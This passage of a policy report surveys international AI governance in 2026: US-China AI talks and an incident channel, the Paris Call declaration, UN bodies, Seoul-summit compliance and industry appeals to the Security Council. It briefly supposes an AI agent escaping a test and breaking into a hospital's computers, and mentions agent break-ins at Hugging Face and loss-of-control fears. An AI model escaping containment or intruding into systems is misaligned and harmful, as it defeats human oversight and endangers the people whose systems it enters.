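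*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September statements, which are almost identical. The American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI, where the Chinese one refers to AI, and it promises the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

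An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation and help the hospital remove the agent. But the published passages don't define an incident or set a time limit for reporting one. The US government might also not know about the escape. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, no federal agency had advance visibility into the break-in at Hugging Face.

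*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) is the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The account records no agreement on AI. It also does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue, which both governments had promised to hold by the end of that month.

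Officials and journalists described larger results. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said the two leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

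If Bessent is right, the two countries have gone well beyond Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switches the system on. Neither requirement would restrict the training of frontier models.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and published a declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and the Government of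 the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments. It lists nine of the ten companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, though Bessent took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Most of the leading developers are therefore outside the reach of the signatory governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises to these governments that the United States has not made.

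Some of the promises go further than laws that apply only at release. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, "including during training and internal use", and to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. The signatories also promise to share information about serious incidents, develop common testing methods and publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments are to give whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns.

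Other promises are loosely worded. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and without a law the developer decides when that is. All signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which has little effect in a country without such standards. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. It contains no deadlines and no shared limit on acceptable risk, and it assigns nobody to check compliance. The word "verification" is missing from Canada's copy of the text, but the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it in a list of urgent priorities.

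### The United Nations

The UN's work on AI involves many more countries, and its bodies mostly inform and advise. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to governments and others. The panel summarises existing research every year but may not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. The Assembly planned the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each ends with a summary by its chairs, so governments don't have to negotiate a common text. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against.

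On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The call is not binding, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to lead most of the work.

The Security Council could go further, since it can impose obligations on every UN member, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States, has a veto. At the Council's meeting on AI on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants to pursue a single set of global safety standards when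 Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 decides by consensus, so he would also need American consent.

### Why governments prefer promises to treaties

In 2000, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why governments may prefer non-binding agreements. Such agreements are quicker to negotiate, limit governments' independence less and are easier to change when nobody yet knows which rules will work. All three reasons apply to AI. The Framework Convention has one ratification more than two years after it opened for signature, while the leaders in Paris published their declaration on the day they met. In the US, a treaty usually needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but a president can approve a fact sheet alone. A compute threshold written into a treaty could also be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

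Companies can also sign a declaration, which is another advantage for AI. Normally, only states and international organisations join treaties, so a treaty applies to a developer only through its own country's laws.

The disadvantage is that a government can break a promise as easily as it made one. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that even high compliance may only mean that an agreement requires little more than its members would have done anyway. A good record of compliance with AI declarations would therefore not be enough to show that the declarations had changed what governments do.

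### Did companies and governments keep earlier promises?

The best test of these agreements so far is the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more later made the same promise. Each framework was to define the level at which risks became intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

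The first part of the Seoul promise had a partial effect. By late 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted published frameworks from twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories and from no other developers. Several companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs in the last days before the deadline, which suggests that the summit influenced at least the timing. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and promised a finished version within three months, but took about six.

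It is much harder to tell whether companies kept the second part, because each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed it. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, but that was after the summer's break-ins, and there is no evidence that it acted because of its Seoul commitment. The advocacy group ARI found that all three leading developers have since weakened or worked around their safety commitments, which suggests that they did not keep this part.

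In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing the model's safety information at the same time. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

The most detailed scoring covers domestic US promises that 16 companies made to the Biden White House from 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these promises with what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. These figures measure disclosure better than security, because a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose how would also have scored badly.

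Governments have kept some of their promises on AI. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, they supported a shared scientific report on AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. They have been less consistent about signing new agreements. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025.

The strongest evidence that these voluntary promises matter as a step towards enforceable rules is that California, New York and Illinois later required large developers to publish safety frameworks.

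### Appeals from inside the industry

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary could all sign it. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure support for a treaty like MIRI's.

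Executives made a similar appeal to the Security Council in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each speaker wanted.

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests and notice of major incidents |
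| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did; more open-source tools |
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | A common definition of an incident; shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |

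*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio, a computer scientist, also called for licences for frontier AI. The others mostly asked for standards and information. All four wanted better reporting of incidents, which would be the easiest measure to adopt. Amodei's request for verification would be harder to meet than his first example, which would change little by itself because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits states from developing biological weapons by any method.

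Delangue disagreed with the others about the main danger. He thought it was the unequal distribution of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else, more than the technology itself. He believed an agreement that restricted open models to reduce misuse would make that inequality worse. He also warned against letting frightening stories drive decisions.

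### Would an agreement help rivals?

The main American objection to restraint is that the United States would lose its lead. Vice President JD Vance argued in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. This is a good argument against pausing alone or agreeing to a joint limit that nobody can check, but a weak one against an incident channel or common tests, which slow nobody down. Inspectors and satellites could check some limits on large data centres, but the agreements of 2026 provide for neither.

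Trump also opposed international regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, on the same day he discussed cooperation with Xi, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants a loose agreement with China alone.

Many Chinese commentators distrust American motives in turn. Before the September summit, state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and predicted further controls on Chinese AI (Asia Times, 2026). Washington did add the controls they predicted, issuing its new rules on chips in foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new rules among the main threats to the two countries' truce.

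In its own documents, China supports safety rules but opposes these controls. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for keeping AI under human control, testing systems according to their risk and giving developing countries a larger voice through the UN. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. A year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones.

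At the Security Council, China again called for shared governance while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Beijing may sincerely fear losing control of AI, but it would also gain from rules that slowed the leading American developers or loosened the supply of chips. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. However, a binding limit would require the United States to give up some of its lead and China to give up some of the secrecy around its data centres, which each government now treats as an advantage.
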